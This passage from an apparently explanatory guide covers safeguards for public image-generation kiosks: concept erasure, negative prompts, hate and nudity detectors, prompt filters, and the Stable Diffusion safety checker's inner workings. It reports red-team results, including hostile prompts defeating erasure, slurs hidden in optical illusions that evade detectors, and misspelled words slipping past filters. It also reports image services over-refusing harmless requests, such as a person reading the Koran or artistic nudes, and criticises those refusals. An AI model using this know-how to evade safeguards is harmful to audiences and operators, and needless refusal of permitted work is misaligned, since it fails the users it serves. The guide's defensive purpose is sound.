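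The drawback is that related or even unrelated content may suffer. An operator also cannot adjust the erasure as easily as a list of words, and needs a model whose weights are available. Jain and colleagues compared several erasure methods with those that act during generation, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Type | Nudity, hostile prompts | Nudity, I2P | FID (lower is better) | Match to caption (higher is better) |
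|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 92% | 17.8% | 16.7 | 0.304 |
| Negative prompt | During generation | 36% | 0.7% | 18.3 | 0.301 |
| SLD, maximum | During generation | 43% | 1.7% | 28.8 | 0.284 |
| TraSCE | During generation | 11% | 0.5% | 17.4 | 0.299 |
| ESD | Erasure, retraining | 15% | 2.9% | 18.2 | 0.302 |
| UCE | Erasure, direct edit | 17% | 0.9% | 18.0 | 0.302 |
| MACE | Erasure, retraining and direct edit | 1% | 1.5% | 16.8 | 0.287 |
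| AdvUnlearn | Erasure, retraining | 0% | 0.3% | 18.8 | 0.286 |
| SalUn | Erasure, retraining | 0% | 0.02% | 44.2 | 0.262 |

(The hostile-prompt figures pool all the nudity sets by size.)

SalUn almost eliminated nudity but badly degraded its other pictures. Peng and colleagues also found that its images barely matched their prompts. MACE and AdvUnlearn kept good picture quality, with a moderate loss in how well pictures matched captions. On the non-hostile I2P prompts, however, a plain negative prompt did better than MACE and ESD, so erasure is not always the better choice for preventing accidental nudity.

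Erasing nudity also doesn't remove violence. On Jain and colleagues' 750 hostile prompts for violence, ESD let through 86% and UCE 90%, although these figures may depend on which concepts the researchers erased. Newer image networks can also be harder to edit. On FLUX.1 [dev], UCE reduced the explicit I2P images from 605 to 173 but raised FID from 20 to 31. EraseAnything, a method designed for such models, left 199 explicit images but raised FID only to 22.

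Success rates for erasure also vary a lot between studies. Jain and colleagues found that 15% of hostile prompts defeated ESD. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reported 60%, using overlapping prompt sets but a different rule for counting an image as nude. A single low percentage in a paper is therefore not a reliable guide to the rate an operator should expect.

### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control*, published in October 2026, describes an add-on for two existing safeguards, SLD and SAFREE. SAFREE filters unsafe meaning out of the encoded prompt before the image network uses it. Each safeguard uses a single description of unsafe content to determine what to avoid, how to correct it and when to stop. This works poorly when harmful and harmless content overlap, as in a request for an underwear advertisement.

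The add-on makes these decisions separately at each step, using predictions that the safeguard has already calculated:

1. It estimates how strongly the current picture points towards unsafe content, and how much a correction would interfere with what the visitor asked for.
2. It then chooses between a full correction, a correction without the part that would damage the wanted content, and no extra correction at all.
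3. It scales the chosen correction to roughly the strength of the original safeguard's, and starts to fade it out after 72% of the steps.

On about 1,200 hostile prompts for nudity, it cut the prompts' success rate from 83% to 15% with SLD and from 56% to 15% with SAFREE. Five doctoral students judged 1,000 images per method without knowing which method had made each one. They rated 15% of the images from the SLD version unsafe, and 13% of those from the SAFREE version.

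The gains on a broader set of unsafe prompts were smaller. Across seven categories, the average share of images flagged by the automatic detector fell from 17% to 13% with SLD and from 15% to 9% with SAFREE. The share flagged by human judges fell from 18% to 12% with SLD, but only from 13% to 11% with SAFREE. Violence remained the most common failure for both, at 19% with SLD and 15% with SAFREE on the automatic measure.

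With SAFREE, the add-on increased the time per picture only slightly, from 4.94 to 5.10 seconds on an H100, a fast data-centre card. Adding it to either safeguard improved FID, but pictures matched their captions slightly less well. SLD with the add-on still had a much worse FID than the unprotected model, at 33 compared with 25, so SAFREE is the better base for it.

The paper doesn't test the add-on against a plain negative prompt, so its advantage over the simplest safeguard is unknown. The paper also comes without code, so an operator would have to program the method from the description. SLD and SEGA are easier to try because both are part of Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for running diffusion models. Jain and colleagues have published the code for TraSCE.

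## Guarding against hateful imagery

A negative prompt can steer a model away from nudity because naked bodies look enough alike. It is harder to use against hateful images, which have no common appearance. One might contain a swastika, another a Nazi salute, and a third might be an ordinary photograph with a cruel caption.

Words and objects that are harmless on their own can be offensive in combination. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, give the example of "yellow fever", which in a hospital means a disease but can refer to a sexual preference when it appears beside certain groups of people. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, describe how setting, clothing, props and the way figures interact can all carry a racist stereotype, as a watermelon does in one of their pictures. Adding "watermelon" to the negative prompt would spoil harmless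 still lifes and wouldn't block caricatures that use other imagery.

### What the word "hate" steers away from

The 20-term safety list begins with "hate". Schramowski and colleagues measured the whole list as a negative prompt in each I2P category, and their results for hate look encouraging:

| I2P category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With the negative prompt | Reduction | Stable Diffusion 2.0, no safeguard |
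|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 66% | 29% |
| Hate | 40% | 18% | 55% | 44% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 44% | 44% |

However, these figures are weak evidence about hateful imagery. All the prompts in the hate category came from one Lexica search for the word "hate", which could return angry faces or grim scenes that demean nobody. Q16 and NudeNet then classified the generated images as inappropriate or not in general, so no step checked for an attack on a group. The list's other 19 terms, such as "violence" and "cruelty", may also account for most of the effect.

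A text encoder may associate abusive language partly with lettering. When Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion toxic sentences from a collection made for testing language models, it produced mostly fragments of unreadable text. Similarly, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) report in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* that Stable Diffusion 3.5, given a crude phrase for a squalid place, drew the words themselves. Using "hate" as a negative term might therefore partly steer the model away from images of text.

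CLIP seems to have learned some link between hate and racist imagery. Chu and colleagues mapped how parts of a racist picture of a cat responded to the phrase "hateful content", and found that the stereotyped elements responded to it. This was one selected picture, so it doesn't show that the link is strong enough to steer image generation.

An operator can get a rough idea of what the negative term "hate" suppresses by entering it as the main prompt, in private, with 20 different seeds. This works because the network makes the same kind of prediction from text in the main prompt as from text in the negative prompt. If the pictures show scowling men and graffiti, the term will do little about a smiling caricature.

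### *Unsafe Diffusion* and later measurements

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unsafe Diffusion*, carried out an early comparison of unsafe output across models. They chose four open models and gave them four sets of prompts:

- 500 toxic posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for racist content
- 404 prompts from Lexica, found with keywords for unsafe content
- 30 prompts that they wrote to request unsafe pictures
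- 500 captions of everyday photographs, as a harmless comparison

Each model made three pictures per prompt, 17,208 in total. The researchers labelled 800 of them by hand and used those labels to train and test a classifier for five categories: sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. (Jeon and colleagues later used this classifier, MHSC, as their alternative to Q16.) These are the shares of pictures it judged unsafe:

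| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent Diffusion | DALL·E 2-demo | DALL·E mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 18% | 22% | 8% | 16% |
| Lexica | 39% | 25% | 14% | 33% |
| Written to be unsafe | 69% | 30% | 27% | 77% |
| Everyday captions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| All | 19% | 16% | 7% | 17% |

The average over all the pictures was 14.6%, but that depends on the mix of prompts. It would have been about 22% without the everyday captions. For those captions alone it was 0.5%, close to the 1% that Friedrich and colleagues later found for safe prompts.

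Hateful pictures were much rarer, making up only 2.7% of the output even in the worst model, DALL·E mini. That figure is uncertain because just 35 of the 800 labelled pictures were hateful, too few to train a classifier well, and the three labellers agreed only moderately on the categories. Yet DALL·E mini had the smallest share of hateful training images of the four models, which fits Friedrich and colleagues' finding that hateful output doesn't follow the share of unsafe training images.

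The study also examined hateful memes, which are pictures that people copy and adapt to attack a person or group. Qu and colleagues first entered the names of 20 memes popular on 4chan. Three of the models produced none of them, while DALL·E mini produced four, including one hateful meme, Pepe the Frog. The researchers then adapted Stable Diffusion to existing hateful memes, and 24% of the resulting pictures successfully combined the meme with a chosen target. That figure applies to a determined attacker who controls the model, so it doesn't measure the risk from a visitor at a kiosk.

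Some of these early models produced fewer unsafe pictures because they understood prompts poorly, and newer models have less of that protection. Leng and colleagues reused many of the 2023 prompts on two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and five image generators built on language models. The language-based generators produced more unsafe pictures, averaging between 30% and 61% on longer versions of the 30 unsafe prompts, compared with 20% and 28% for the two Stable Diffusion versions. But on 50 complicated 4chan posts, the Stable Diffusion versions produced garbled pictures 80% and 66% of the time, and the detector classed nearly all garbled pictures as safe. On Chinese translations of the long prompts, both Stable Diffusion versions had an unsafe rate of zero because they didn't understand the text, while some of the other generators still produced unsafe pictures. The researchers didn't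 report results for hateful images separately.

Chu and colleagues tested whether image models current in 2026 would produce hateful pictures. They described or supplied scenes that mock Asian, Black, Jewish or Muslim people, and asked for the same scenes with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or a Labubu doll as the characters. Of 14,250 planned requests, 88% led to a hateful picture. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused most often, but still produced hateful pictures for 67% to 75% of requests, depending on the task. It also refused fewer requests in Chinese than in English. All the requests were deliberately hateful, so the results don't predict how often hateful pictures appear by accident. But an operator who allows free typing cannot rely on the model's own safeguards to block hateful requests.

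### Whether software recognises hateful pictures

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models on pictures that openly showed a slur or a hate symbol, then on optical illusions that concealed one. In these illusions, a viewer sees an ordinary scene close up and the hateful message from further away. Chu and colleagues tested five detectors on their pictures of animal characters. The table gives the share of hateful pictures that the best and worst detectors caught:

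| Hateful content | Pictures | Best detector | Worst detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur shown openly | 23 | GPT-4o, 100% | Google SafeSearch and a Microsoft service, 0% |
| Symbol shown openly | 39 | GPT-4o, 100% | OpenAI's moderation service, 3% |
| Scene with animal characters | 4,370 | GPT-5.5, 74% | LlavaGuard, 28% |
| Slur hidden in an illusion | 604 | Q16, 21% | Several, under 1% |
| Symbol hidden in an illusion | 967 | Q16, 24.5% | Several, under 1% |

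The choice of detector matters even when a symbol is in plain view. A commercial moderation service with a "hate" category may still miss most swastikas. Chu and colleagues dropped two such services from their main test because neither caught any of 30 hateful pictures of people. Q16 caught 85% of the openly shown symbols, but human labellers had judged about half of the pictures it flagged in *Unsafe Diffusion* to be safe.

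Hateful images with animal characters are harder to detect because some detectors seem to rely on human faces. Q16 gave one anti-Asian caricature a hate score of 0.73, but only 0.34 when a cat replaced the person. An operator might choose cartoon animals for a family installation to avoid nudity, but that choice also makes hateful scenes harder to catch.

In Chu and colleagues' remedy, a vision-language model describes the scene, a language model rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, and another judges the rewritten text. This caught 93% of the hateful pictures, with three false positives among 3,650 harmless ones. The misses included pictures whose first description left out a small prop or background writing. The harmless pictures mostly showed everyday scenes, so the false positive rate could be higher in, say, an exhibition about the history of racism.

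Captions also make hateful images harder to detect, because a picture and words that are harmless separately can be hateful together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared vision-language models on hateful memes. The best, GPT-4o-mini, reached an F1 score of only 0.62, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false positives. Another model missed roughly 70% of the hateful memes. A third accurately described a meme about a family trip in Mexico but failed to identify the cruel joke. Larger, newer models may do better.

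Automated checks can miss nearly all hateful messages hidden in illusions. GPT-4o recognised every openly shown symbol but only about 3% of the hidden ones, and Stable Diffusion's built-in filter blocked just 3% of the illusions the researchers generated. The three human annotators did better, immediately noticing 81% of the hidden symbols, but they missed 59% of the hidden slurs, so one quick look by a person is not enough.

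Qu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82% by blurring a copy of the picture and then increasing its contrast. An ordinary visitor with a text box is unlikely to produce an illusion with a hidden message, so this check is more useful where the picture follows the shape of something the visitor supplies, such as a photo or a shadow. Staff should also look at a small version of each picture, since visitors across the hall may see a message that is invisible on a laptop at arm's length.

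### Demeaning stereotypes nobody requested

A picture can demean people even if the request isn't hateful and the picture contains no hateful symbol. Two examples from de Groote and Riccio's study are a Maori woman with bare shoulders and a nude gay couple. Another is the link between nationality and nudity in early Stable Diffusion. In Schramowski and colleagues' "[country] body" experiment, filtering the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 lowered the average rate of nudity from about 35% to 12%.

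The direction of a bias can vary from model to model. Leng and colleagues gave several generators sexual prompts that didn't specify a gender. One model drew women in 80% of the pictures, while another drew men in 82%. An operator therefore can't assume that a known bias in one model carries over to its replacement.

A filter that checks one picture at a time will miss many stereotypes. A single picture of a Black gang member may look unremarkable, and the insult becomes visible only when Black people keep appearing in that role. To find these patterns, an operator can generate 50 pictures for "a doctor", "a thief" or "a family from Morocco" and look at each set together. A negative prompt can't easily correct the patterns, because "stereotype" has no particular appearance. Specifying a person's clothes, job and surroundings in the main prompt leaves less for the model to fill in, though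 the output may not match the prompt.

### Blocking the names of groups

Blocking words such as "Muslim", "Jewish" or "gay" to prevent hateful pictures would also stop Muslim, Jewish and gay visitors from depicting themselves.

Commercial services have made this mistake. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, sent 161 prompts to five models, most of them asking for realistic pictures of people. The services blocked or restricted 24% of the 805 attempts. Twenty of the prompts concerned ethnicity or religion, and three of these ran into trouble with at least one model:

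| Restricted by at least one model | Accepted by all five |
|---|---|
| A person reading the Koran in public | A person reading the Torah or the Bible in public |
| A person from Gaza | A person from Israel |
| A fundamentalist Muslim | A fundamentalist Christian or Jew |

In tests by Riccio and colleagues, the services restricted portraits of an obese person and a person with severe acne but allowed portraits of people in a hijab or a burka. All five models generated images of a mafia boss and an assassin. The researchers ran each prompt only once per model, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

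A refusal like this could be humiliating on a public screen. A girl who asks for a picture of herself reading the Koran would get an error message in front of her class, moments after a classmate got a picture with a Bible. Putting a group's name in the negative prompt is arguably worse, because the pictures stop showing that group without any visible refusal, and staff may never notice. Group names therefore belong in neither the blocklist nor the negative prompt. A check that considers the whole request can, in principle, distinguish a Jewish wedding from an antisemitic joke.

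### What an installation can do

**Naming specific symbols.** The I2P results don't cover negative terms such as "swastika", since the 20-term list names no symbols. The support for such terms is indirect and comes from ordinary objects, which negative prompts often remove, though far from always. Naming a symbol also works only if the model has learned it. "Happy Merchant" is the name of an antisemitic caricature, but three of the four models in *Unsafe Diffusion* couldn't draw any of the memes requested by name. Such a model might take the term literally and only avoid pictures of happy merchants. Entering each name as the main prompt will show whether it is worth including.

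Removing legible text has better evidence behind it. Kumar and colleagues asked five models for pictures containing offensive words, then used software to read the lettering and judge whether it was offensive. This method caught 91% of the pictures from FLUX, 76% from Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% from the older SDXL, while Stable Diffusion's own filter caught between 27% and 46%. Many words got through because the model had misspelled them slightly, although people could still read them. An installation can avoid that problem by rejecting or blurring any picture with lettering, without judging whether the words are offensive. This also removes harmless shop signs and birthday banners, and it does nothing about symbols or caricatures.

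**Restricting sources and poses.** Chu and colleagues' editing tests strongly support checking every source picture. They replaced the people in 30 hateful pictures with animals or a doll, and 89% of the edited pictures were still hateful. The originals came from Wikimedia Commons, a public archive where an operator might well look for artworks. Operators therefore can't rely on restyling a demeaning scene to make it harmless. The case for restricting poses rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Offering a few fixed poses would exclude salutes more reliably than trying to recognise them, but it would take away much of the fun of an installation like Artworks Reimagined.

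**It helps to have people review the pictures.** They can recognise a local insult or religious reference that software misses, but only if they know it. In Chu and colleagues' study, annotators agreed on 96% of the pictures after being trained and given the original scenes for comparison. The labellers in *Unsafe Diffusion* agreed much less, though they had to sort pictures into several categories. Agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, but the contrast suggests giving them examples and a sheet of known symbols. Someone from the communities the installation is likely to depict can also help. For example, a reviewer would need to know about Karbala to see why the silhouette holding a camel's head, which looked like a glitch, might offend.

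## Filtering requests and finished images

Automatic filters can check the request before the model generates an image (prompt filters) or the finished image before anyone sees it (output filters). Prompt filters save the time of generating an image from a bad request, but only output filters check what the audience would see.

### Checking the request

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. It works almost instantly, and staff can read it and add to it, but it ignores context. In their audit of five commercial models, Riccio and colleagues found that all five rejected any prompt containing "nude" or a related word, even "an image of visitors viewing a nude sculpture in a museum". Yet several of the models produced nude figures when given prompts that didn't contain the word but requested new versions of famous nudes, such as Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*.

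A text classifier is a small model trained on examples of safe and unsafe prompts. It scores the whole request, so it can catch a harmful request even when none of its words are on a blocklist.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, compared both kinds of prompt filter with two output filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a set of 6,432 harmful prompts, made two images for each and counted a prompt as unsafe if either image was. These are the shares of prompts that still produced an unsafe image:

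| Filter | Explicit sexual | Borderline sexual | Bloody | Terrifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 68% | 85% |
| Word list | 2% | 1% | 12% | 22% |
| Text classifier | 1% | 7% | 26% | 28% |
| Nudity detector (output) | 17% | 11% | 67% | 84% |
| Q16 (output) | 83% | 84% | 18% | 25% |
| All four together | 0% | 0% | 11% | 18% |

The word list did well in a test that favoured it. The researchers had rewritten the prompts to make their harmful content clear. They had also compiled the list themselves for the categories in the test, because existing lists missed too much. An operator who downloads a ready-made list will probably get worse results.

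In principle, a large language model can follow a written policy and take context into account. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 combines such a filter with a check on the finished image. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested DALL-E 3 with 1,800 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful counterparts. Through the developer interface, it refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts and 57% of the harmful ones. In ChatGPT, where the researchers suspect OpenAI applied stricter rules, it refused 52% and 76%, respectively. An operator who tries out a service on its website may therefore be testing a different filter from the one the installation will use.

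Context still caused mistakes. Among prompts about illegal activities, the ChatGPT version refused 74% of the harmless ones but only 67% of the harmful ones. In one pair, it refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but not a realistic scene of smugglers doing the same.

### Rewriting the request

A language model can also rewrite a request instead of refusing it. Cheng and colleagues had one rewrite harmless prompts that sounded sexual. Refusals fell from 36.5% to 7% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, but only from 68% to 50.5% for Google's Imagen 3. Just 66% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, and just 44% of those about illegal activities did. Adding a safe context, such as an educational purpose, usually preserved the meaning, but replacing the sensitive words often changed it.

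These tests show that visitors may get a picture of something they didn't ask for, without knowing why. They don't show whether rewriting prevents unsafe pictures, because they measured refusals. Rewriting can add details about people that the visitor never mentioned, so the prompt filter should check the rewritten text as well as the original.

### Why innocent requests get through

Prompt filters cannot reliably prevent explicit pictures that come from innocent requests such as "japanese body", because the text contains nothing objectionable.

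Cheng and colleagues found the same problem in a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It produced harmful pictures for about 11% of their harmless prompts, and for 6% of those in the sexual category, according to a majority vote of three vision-language models. Even a perfect prompt filter would not have prevented this, because the prompts themselves were harmless. They all touched on sensitive subjects, though, so a typical visitor's request would be less likely to produce a harmful picture.

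### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The best-known output filter is the safety checker that came with the first public versions of Stable Diffusion. Its developers did not document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it operates:

1. **Encoding.** CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a list of numbers. CLIP gives similar numbers to a picture and a caption that fits it, so a picture of a nude lands close to the word "nude".
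2. **Comparison.** The checker measures how similar these numbers are to those of 17 fixed concepts.
3. **Extra caution.** It also compares the picture with three "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. If the picture matches one of them, the checker lowers its thresholds for the other 17.
4. **Decision.** Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold. If the picture exceeds any of them, the software replaces it with a black picture.

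If a concept has a threshold of 0.20, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 to it normally passes. If the picture also matches a special care concept, the checker adds 0.01 to the score, bringing it to 0.205, and blacks out the picture.

*Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reproduces the filter's code, which includes a number called "adjustment" that operators can raise to make the filter stricter. In that version, however, a match with a special care concept resets the number to 0.01. An operator who had raised it to 0.05 would get a weaker check on pictures that resemble children, so both the initial value and the reset value need changing.

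The published code contains the 17 concepts only as numbers. Rando and colleagues identified 15 of them exactly and found close matches for the other two. All of them concern nudity or sex. The checker has no concept for blood, wounds, weapons or hateful symbols, and it did not block the violent pictures the researchers tried. The researchers concluded that the checker is probably unsuitable where safety standards are high.

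Cheng and colleagues' tests with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large confirm that the checker is narrow. It blocked pictures for 16.5% of the harmful sexual prompts, 1.5% of the violent ones and 1% of the discriminatory ones. About 60% of the sexual prompts still produced a harmful picture that it missed, so it caught only about a fifth of the harmful sexual pictures. In Meng and colleagues' tests on version 1.4, it removed about two thirds of the sexual images. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, so an operator can't assume that the better figure applies.

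The checker also blocks harmless pictures. Boykis asked for dolphins and got a black picture. Rando and colleagues asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 non-explicit pictures. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW".

Schramowski and colleagues left the checker out of their measurements because of its high false positive rate, but still considered it suitable for warning users and for keeping possibly inappropriate pictures off a display. The distinction makes sense for a public screen, where an unnecessary retry usually does less harm than showing a nude image.

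### Nudity detectors and vision-language models

Unlike the checker, NudeNet searches a picture for body parts and gives each one a confidence score. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), for example, discards every detection with a score below 0.6. Operators can lower that threshold and choose which body parts count, which makes NudeNet easier to adapt to a children's screen.

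A vision-language model can check a generated image against a written policy. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers gave an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a list of ten categories, including hate, violence and sexuality, and told it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the image contained any of them. An operator can change such a policy by editing its text.

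Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight detectors on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures that they had labelled by hand. The table shows F1 scores for the AI-generated ones (1 is a perfect score). A dash means that the detector does not cover the category:

| Detector | Sexual | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.73 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.60 | – | – |
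| Q16 | – | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| MHSC | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA (open vision-language model) | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4V | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Both the checker and NudeNet did better on real pictures, with scores of 0.83 and 0.65. One reason is that AI-generated nudes often look like paintings, which detectors trained on photographs tend to miss. To test this, Qu and colleagues turned unsafe photographs into oil paintings and found that detection generally got worse as the style became stronger. This is a problem for installations that imitate paintings, like Artworks Reimagined.

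The wording of the prompt also affected GPT-4V's score. When Qu and colleagues asked it to classify a picture as safe or unsafe, it scored 0.61 over all categories. Giving it definitions of unsafe content and telling it to ignore its own definitions raised the score to 0.71. In a run of 1,000 pictures, each check took about three seconds and cost about two cents. That would be fast enough for most kiosks but not for live video.

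Later studies give very different accuracy figures, largely because some tests are harder than others:

- Leng and colleagues compared three detectors with human judgements of 400 generated pictures. OpenAI's moderation service agreed with people on 89% of them, MHSC on 73.5% and Stable Diffusion's checker on only 59%.
- *SafetyPairs* (2025) used pairs of closely matched pictures, one safe and one unsafe. No general vision-language model exceeded 76% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. The most common mistake was to call both pictures safe.
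- Zhang and colleagues reached 92% with a small vision-language model, but they told it which harmful details to look for in each picture. An installation with free typing doesn't have that information in advance.

The 89% is encouraging, but it covers a mixture of content, and the same service caught only 3% of openly shown hate symbols in an earlier test. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also found that most of what moderation tools flagged was harmful, but that the tools missed a lot of harmful content and couldn't effectively flag stereotypes or hate speech.

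Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) is an open model built to check real and generated pictures for sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content, but it has no category for hate. It is small enough to run locally. However, according to *SafeVision* (2025), small vision-language models often do worse than traditional classifiers, while large ones are slow and expensive.

A kiosk can reasonably combine a nudity detector set to a low threshold with a capable vision-language model given a written policy. The detector consistently checks for bare skin, and the vision-language model covers gore and at least some hateful pictures.

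### Google's safety settings

Operators who use a hosted model depend on the provider's filters but can often adjust them. Google Cloud documents two main settings for Imagen:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety threshold | block_low_and_above | Blocks the most pictures |
| | block_medium_and_above | The default |
| | block_only_high | Blocks the fewest pictures |
| People | dont_allow | No people or faces |
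| | allow_adult | Adults only, including celebrities |
| | allow_all | Everyone, including children |

The threshold names are easy to misread. "block_only_high" blocks only the pictures with the highest risk ratings, though its name sounds strict. A children's screen needs "block_low_and_above".

The default setting for generating people depends on the model. Imagen 4 allows people of all ages, while many earlier versions allow only adults, so an operator who changes models could start generating pictures of children without noticing. Setting the value explicitly is safer. Excluding people altogether is probably the strongest protection against nudity and suits a landscape or animal theme, but it prevents visitors from making pictures of themselves.

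By default, Imagen rewrites prompts to improve the pictures and gives a reason code when it blocks something. An operator can also request scores for 12 categories, including "Porn", "Hate" and "Violence". Logging these helps staff see whether the filter repeatedly blocks one kind of harmless request.

Cheng and colleagues found that Imagen 3 refused all the harmful sexual prompts, 60% of the violent ones and 23% of the discriminatory ones. It also refused 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded sexual.

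### Art and false positives

Art venues have a particular problem with false positives, because nudes are a normal part of their collections. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, ran three open detectors on contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored, on nudes from WikiArt and on pornography. These are the shares that each detector flagged:

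| Pictures | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 censored artworks | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| 3,173 WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| 3,043 pornographic pictures | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, flagged the least art because it is more permissive, and it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes more often than male ones. Adding text descriptions to the visual check made it better at distinguishing art from pornography.

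The researchers count every artistic nude as safe, so every flag on one is a false positive. An operator who hosts school classes may not consider them all safe. For that operator, NudeNet would miss too much, because it flags 8% of painted nudes and would let the other 92% reach the screen.

A museum can reasonably hang a Titian nude and still refuse to generate new nudes, because no curator chooses the generated images and one might resemble a visitor. The museum should decide this before opening and design the installation to match. If the menu offers a famous nude but the filter blocks every result, visitors may think the museum is ashamed of its own collection, so it would be better to leave that artwork off the menu.

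If an operator leaves the decision to a provider, the provider may block or restrict most requests for artistic nudity. In Riccio and colleagues' earlier audit, DALL-E 3, used through Microsoft's image service, did so for 83% of such prompts. These included references to African tribal art, Indian sculpture and Australian rock art, where nudity can have quite different meanings.

False positives also increase quickly as a filter becomes stricter. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) illustrates setting a threshold by scoring a large set of generated pictures and blocking the 5% with the highest scores for sexual content. If 1 picture in 1,000 is explicit, this rule blocks 50 in every 1,000, and at least 49 of those are not explicit. That may be acceptable on a screen that can quietly make another picture, but not if each block embarrasses someone.

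### What visitors should see

When the models in Riccio and colleagues' audit withheld something, users might get a refusal, a black screen, a blurred picture, a request for a more specific prompt or fewer pictures than usual. Most of these are poor choices for a public screen. A black screen looks like a breakdown. Blurring leaves shapes and skin colours visible and makes people curious. Stable Diffusion's warning includes the words "potential NSFW content", which would lead a crowd to think that a child's request had produced something pornographic.

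The least conspicuous option is to make several pictures and show only those that pass the filter. If none passes, the screen can show a picture that staff approved in advance, with a neutral message such as "That one didn't work. Please try again." The message should be the same whatever the reason, since the model or the filter may be at fault. Details should go in a log that only staff can read. If the filter crashes or takes too long, the installation should treat the picture as blocked.

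Automatic retries need a limit. If a request always produces an explicit picture and the filter misses 10% of such pictures, a single attempt has a 10% chance of putting one on screen. With up to four attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. After one failed retry, showing an approved picture is safer than trying again.

### How layers add up

Suppose 1 picture in 1,000 is explicit and the output filter misses 10% of explicit pictures. Then 1 picture in 10,000 is explicit and gets through. A screen that shows 1,000 pictures a day would show an explicit one every ten days on average, compared with one a day without the filter.

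This multiplication is valid only if the two errors are independent, meaning the filter catches the same share of explicit pictures from this installation as it did in the test behind the 10% figure. It often catches a smaller share, because pictures that get past one safeguard tend to be harder for the next one to catch.

For example, imagine an installation that would produce 1,000 explicit pictures in a million without any safeguards. Most look like photographs, and some look like paintings. A negative prompt removes 95% of the first kind but only 20% of the second:

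| | Like photographs | Like paintings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures without safeguards | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share the filter misses | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Left after the negative prompt | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Left after the negative prompt and the filter | 1 | 66 | 67 |

Multiplying the totals would predict about 13 explicit pictures (10% of 125). The number in this example is five times higher because most of the explicit pictures that the negative prompt fails to prevent are paintings, which this filter rarely catches. The figures are invented, but the mildest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion can in fact leave nudity in pictures that look like oil paintings, and detectors trained on photographs often miss it there.

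Zhang and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. If their four filters had missed prompts independently, only about 1.2% of the prompts for bloody images would have got past all four, judging by how each filter did alone. In fact 11.2% did, compared with 11.6% that got past the word list alone, so the other three filters caught almost nothing that the word list missed.

False positives also overlap between detectors. The three detectors in Riccio and colleagues' art study all flagged the same 81 WikiArt nudes, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of about seven. Some pictures are harder to judge than others, and detectors also share components. Q16, MHSC and Stable Diffusion's checker all rely on CLIP, so all three can misclassify a picture that CLIP encodes misleadingly.

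Layers therefore work best when they check different things. A fixed menu, a nudity detector and a vision-language model overlap less than three detectors built on CLIP. Each extra filter also blocks more harmless pictures. If three filters each wrongly block 5% of harmless pictures and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. For an installation that produces a thousand harmless pictures a day, that would disappoint roughly 140 visitors, unless it can replace the blocked pictures without anyone noticing.

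## Testing before opening and supervising during use

In March 2024, Washington State's lottery opened a promotional website called Test Drive a Win. Visitors threw a virtual dart at a board of dream holidays and supplied a photo of their face, and the site made a picture of them on the holiday they hit. On 30 March, a 50-year-old woman landed on "swim with the sharks". She says the site showed her sitting topless on a bed, with fish swimming around the room and the lottery's logo in the corner.

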